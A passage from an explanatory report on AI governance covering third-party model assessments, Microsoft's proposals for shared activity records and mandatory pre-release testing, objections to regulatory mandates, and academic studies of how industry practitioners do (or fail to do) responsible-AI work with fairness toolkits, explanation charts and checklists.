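These assessors could go further than an ISO auditor or a Transparency Index researcher. Someone with an employee's access might notice that a system card omitted a failed test, or that a team reran a test until it passed. A narrow scope makes that less likely, because a company tends to define the scope around questions it has already thought of.

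The comparison with bank examiners also has limits. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and a regulator can act on what they find. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it assesses, and it can publish its concerns but can't stop a release. The arrangements are only weeks old. An early sign that they work would be a report containing something the developer would have preferred to keep private.

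### Microsoft's proposals for shared records and mandatory tests

Microsoft made two proposals of its own at the end of 2026. On 17 November, it launched an AI Transparency Initiative with organisations from several industries. Microsoft (2026) starts from the problem that organisations can observe much of the activity around AI models but often can't reconstruct what happened after a request. Anyone investigating a misdirected email would need a record of those events. The gap in Copilot's customer logs showed that it also matters who keeps that record.

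The second proposal goes much further. In its December policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft argues that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release. It wants models checked by the developer, by qualified third parties and, for the gravest risks, by governments. Governments would set safety standards and decide what may proceed and under what conditions. They would also limit AI systems that carry out AI research with little human direction.

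Microsoft also asks for each agent to have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions that fit its task. It wants controls outside the model to enforce these limits and keep records that others can verify. The most consequential systems should have an external "safety brake" that can pause or shut them down. Companies would have to report certain critical incidents, but they could report near misses through a protected channel, which might make people more willing to admit them.

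This is a notable position for a company that has mostly set its own thresholds, but it also fits Microsoft's commercial interests. The company already sells identities for agents through Entra, and many of its products run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would bear much of the burden of government testing. These interests may help explain where Microsoft wants the strictest rules, though they don't make the proposals wrong. The paper's executive summary calls for tests of frontier models and records of what agents do, but not for companies to publish failure rates for ordinary products such as Copilot.

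### The case against heavier mandates

Many people in the industry doubt that legislators can keep up. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that rigid rules like the EU's AI Act struggle to match the pace of the technology, and that standards had given his company a useful structure. The history of prompt-injection tests lends some support to the concern about pace, because a 2024 law requiring a good score on a particular benchmark would now reward companies for a test that the best models pass easily.

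Cost is another objection. CEPA expects that many companies will need both the ISO certificate and the new European standard. Large companies can afford both, but small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. A rule meant to restrain Microsoft or Google could therefore protect them from competitors. Microsoft's proposal partly avoids this by requiring government tests only for the most advanced models.

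Mandates can also make companies less candid. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers say less about risks than about abilities partly because an admission could help someone sue them. If a company must publish every serious flaw it finds, it has a reason to search less thoroughly or describe its findings vaguely. Protected reporting of near misses would reduce that incentive but would keep some information from the public.

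Finally, governments may not be able to carry out the evaluations a mandate requires. A small evaluation team could delay the release of useful models or approve them after a superficial test. A weak test with official backing might be worse than none if customers relied on it. More staff would help, but governments compete for them with companies that pay far more.

These objections are strongest against fixed pass marks and government approval before release. They are weaker against requiring companies to publish results they already have and the methods behind them. Voluntary reporting has not been working well, since fewer than a third of the companies that the Transparency Index researchers approached in 2025 agreed to fill in a report. But a duty to publish would still need two things that New York City's law lacked, a clear definition of which products it covers and someone to check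 the answers.

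## What studies of practitioners have found

Annual reports and audits reveal little about what happens when a product team receives a responsible-AI requirement. Academic researchers have tried to find out by asking practitioners such as engineers, data scientists, designers and responsible-AI specialists.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 of these studies. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Despite these ties, the review is unflattering to companies.

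### How the review was put together

The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases and followed citations. They kept peer-reviewed studies of people who build AI in industry and left out papers that only proposed a tool. The earliest study dates from 2019, and the search ended in August 2025.

| Method | Studies | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 on average |
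| Surveys | 28 | 201 on average, with up to about 1,000 in some |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 on average |
| Contextual inquiry (questioning people about tasks as they do them) | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

Participants came mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, but Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of papers that included Americans, about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Most of the research concerns older predictive models, such as those that score loan applications, so it is weaker evidence about chatbots or agents like Copilot Cowork.

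### What has improved since 2019

Studies published before about 2022 found that responsible-AI work depended largely on a few determined individuals. Many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and some had found biases only by accident. Studies since 2023 describe more organised work. Companies have created dedicated jobs, and some teams routinely test for fairness. More practitioners use toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. Some organisations have turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits, and a few count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

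Many separate studies found a change toward more formal work, so the change is probably real. Its size is hard to judge because the later studies mostly interviewed different people. Once companies had created responsible-AI jobs, researchers could recruit the people who held them, and those people would naturally describe more formal work. The change is also uneven. Balayn and Gadiraju, in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, found that developers had no standard practice for dealing with harms.

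A 2025 study by Vaast comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of any in the review. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Interviewing the same people twice avoids errors from differences between two groups of interviewees. But the study had no comparison group, and it recorded what practitioners thought about their field, not whether their products had changed.

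### Too little training and too little time

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners often lack the expertise or training for responsible-AI work, even when it is their job. More than 120 also report that companies prioritize building and shipping products over this work. More than 100 describe tools and guidelines that are too general to apply to a particular product.

These counts show how often researchers have come across each problem, but not what share of companies have it, because several papers may describe the same large firms and interviewers tend to ask about difficulties.

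The finding on training is consistent with high completion figures such as Microsoft's 99%. A general course can teach everyone that fairness matters and still leave a data scientist unable to choose how to measure it. Deng and colleagues say that awareness has grown but the skills to act on it have lagged behind.

Even skilled practitioners are limited by a lack of time. Participants in two recent studies said deadlines had restricted them to superficial checks for bias. The problem is worse at startups, since many are struggling to survive and have no dedicated staff. Specialists often win support from managers by pointing to a law or to a customer's request for something specific, such as an explanation of how a model reaches its decisions. Regulation may also explain why privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns.

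### Misusing fairness metrics and explanation charts

A fairness toolkit can calculate many metrics, and these can give conflicting results. Suppose a bank's model assesses 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. Sixty applicants in group A would repay the loan, and 30 in group B would. The model approves 54 of the 60 in group A, 27 of the 30 in group B, and nobody else.

- Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay: 54 ÷ 60 = 90% and 27 ÷ 30 = 90%. The model looks perfectly fair.
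- Disparate impact compares approval rates among all applicants, using the same kind of ratio as New York's hiring audits: 27% ÷ 54% = 0.5. The model looks very unfair.

To decide which metric matters, the team would need to know why fewer people in group B repay and whether the repayment records are reliable. A team that runs every metric without understanding any of them can often find one that makes the model look good. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found many practitioners doing something similar, applying all the metrics in a toolkit and then using the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair.

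A related mistake is to delete sensitive information from the data. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched participants try to remove bias by dropping the column for sex. A model can often still infer sex from other details, such as job title or working hours, and without the column the team can no longer measure the gap between men and women.

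Explanation charts can mislead in a different way. Methods such as SHAP estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction and show the results as a chart. Suppose a chart shows that a loan model rates applicants with zero income as unusually safe. In this example, zero means that nobody recorded the income, and most of those applicants were existing customers with good records. The chart describes the model correctly and should make a data scientist suspicious. But someone who takes it as proof that the model is sensible may invent a reason for the result, such as wealthy retirees living on savings, and leave the fault in place.

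Deng and colleagues describe data scientists who trusted charts they didn't fully understand and explained away the model's suspicious behaviour. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which people misused interpretability tools or trusted them too much. A manager who checked only that a team had used an approved tool would miss these mistakes.

### Whether anyone has tested the tools' effects

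Better training might stop people from misusing these tools, but it would not show that the tools improve products. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, looked for evidence that they do. They collected 243 tools and removed those that were unavailable or didn't fit their definition, which left 145. They then chose 27 of these for variety, including software, workshop guides and documentation templates, and analysed 37 publications about them.

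Most of the evaluations concerned usability, or how easily people can use the tool. Typically, a participant worked alone through a prepared exercise, often with a familiar public data set such as records from the 1994 US census, and then answered questions. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as the extent to which a causal link can be established between using a tool and the desired outcome in a particular setting. Two of those four examined early effects in a classroom or in pilot workshops rather than effects on a finished product.

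A tool can be easy to use and still change nothing. A tool meant to make a team stop and reconsider can be useful because it is inconvenient, but that interruption might show up as a fault in a usability test. Participants in a usability test also don't have to persuade a manager to delay anything.

The 27 tools are not a representative sample, and the search took place in late 2022. Companies may also have better evaluations that they don't share, but customers and regulators can't rely on those.

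To measure a tool's effectiveness, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education and medicine, where researchers often assign people at random to receive a new method or not. A company could assign its product teams in the same way. In an invented example, 20 teams get a fairness checklist and 20 don't. At the start, the users the products serve worst get a wrong result 10% of the time in both groups. A year later, the figure is 6% with the checklist and 7% without it.

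effect of the checklist = (6 − 10) − (7 − 10) = −1 percentage point

Without the comparison group, the company would have credited the checklist with the whole four-point fall. With so few teams, even the one-point difference could be due to chance.

A real trial would be harder, because products differ, tools change during the trial, and staff who switch teams take their habits with them. Berman and colleagues reply that education researchers run trials even though pupils change classes and governments change policies. When these researchers can't assign people at random, they use methods that approximate a control group. Companies would be familiar with the idea, because they already run randomised experiments on small changes to their apps.

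### A checklist and the question of who decides

In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how practitioners fit a general fairness checklist to their own work. The researchers, all at Microsoft at the time, had developed the checklist earlier. It covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to monitoring after launch.

Researchers interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Participants adapted a checklist to one of their own projects while thinking aloud, and sketched how their team would use it. Only four had already used a checklist on AI fairness or ethics, so much of the evidence is about what they all expected to happen.

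Turning the items into tasks took more work than it seemed from the checklist. One participant loved a question about who gains and who loses power because of the system, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" Someone had to define each task, assign it and find time for it, and employers rarely recognised this as part of the job.

Under the checklist, teams should also consider abandoning a system if they cannot reduce a harm. Participants didn't know who could make that decision. One wondered whether it would be a senior manager or someone with expertise in fairness. Most thought nobody on their team, or perhaps in their organisation, knew enough to approve the completed items. (Microsoft's own process requires named reviewers to approve an impact assessment.) Another participant worried that if a compliance officer imposed the checklist on every project, people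 would "just do it as busywork".

The same participant, who worked on health projects, also gave the best example of a benefit. The team discussed the checklist at the start of each project. When someone later asked why a model included race or gender, the others could point to that discussion, where they had agreed that they needed the information to measure differences between groups. A checklist can therefore improve a team's discussions even if nobody uses it to stop a product. But the participant added that this depends on people taking part in good faith, and didn't know how to bring that about.

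### Staff who have to rely on persuasion

Specialists in responsible AI often know what they would change, but many lack the authority to require it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mainly with current and former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies. They had approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

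The specialists found most colleagues friendly and willing in principle, but could not require changes before a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set the launch dates. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of somebody's product. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when large changes were no longer practical. Specialists had much better experiences when they joined at the design stage.

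The companies' own metrics made the job harder, because managers judged teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. The intern never saw evidence that strong, so the company carried on as before. Engineers also wanted numerical targets. When one specialist recommended a fairness toolkit, they asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer.

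Since the specialists had little formal power, they relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations disrupted. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another specialist avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This approach can work well when a fairer product is also commercially better, but it is less persuasive when the safer choice would cost money.

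Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director outside responsible AI who had never consulted the company's fairness team. The director explained that launches already had reviews and metrics, and that problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Speaking up could also be risky. One specialist left a company after realising that he might have to tell a team to cancel a launch but lacked the seniority or protection to do so safely. These accounts may not be typical, because unhappy employees may have been more willing than others to talk, or more afraid to.

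Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. An auditor with only one such recommendation would count toward the 80%, so the figure doesn't measure the share of recommendations that companies ignored. Some of the recommendations may also have been poor.

### What interviews can and cannot establish

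These interviews can't show that a rule reduced harm. Employees who say a review made their product safer may be right, but they usually don't know how often the product harmed people before and after the review, or what the team would have fixed without it. They may remember one dramatic case better than many routine ones, and they have reasons to present their work as worthwhile. Madaio and colleagues acknowledge that their method depended on what participants could recall or chose to tell them.

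The same caution applies to the complaints. The habit of filling in a checklist may have prevented mistakes that nobody noticed, even if an employee calls it busywork.

It would be easy to conclude that interviews are little more than anecdotes and that only product tests count. But a product test shows whether something went wrong, and usually not why. Interviews can reveal how a sensible requirement becomes a formality. Taken together, the studies suggest a sequence like this:

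1. A company makes a fairness assessment compulsory for every product.
2. The team starts it shortly before launch, because the launch date determines everyone's schedule.
3. Nobody has the training to choose a suitable metric, so the team runs all of them.
4. Some of the results look bad, but nobody knows who could delay the launch.
5. The team records the results, completes the form and ships the product unchanged.

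No study followed one product through all five steps, but researchers have described each kind of problem. In this example, the company could truthfully report that every team had completed its assessment, even though the assessments had not achieved their purpose. Ali and colleagues call this gap between rules, practice and results "decoupling". The term covers both rules that staff ignore and rules they follow without achieving the intended purpose. More enforcement could help when staff ignore a rule, but here it would only produce more completed forms.

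Deng and colleagues warn that regulation can encourage the same thing. They cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, whose work on American anti-discrimination law describes how courts accepted employers' formal procedures as evidence of good faith, even where the employers' practices had not changed. A law that requires AI companies to document their reviews could have a similar result if nobody checks whether the reviews affect decisions.

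Researchers could learn more by combining interviews with product tests. The repeat audit of Microsoft's face analysis measured a large fall in errors, but the auditors could not see which decisions inside the company had produced it. Deng and colleagues want researchers to spend longer inside companies, where they could watch a review take place instead of asking about it months later. They could note when it began, who objected and what the team changed, then compare the product's error rates before and after. But companies would have to let them in, and those with the weakest reviews have the least reason to agree.
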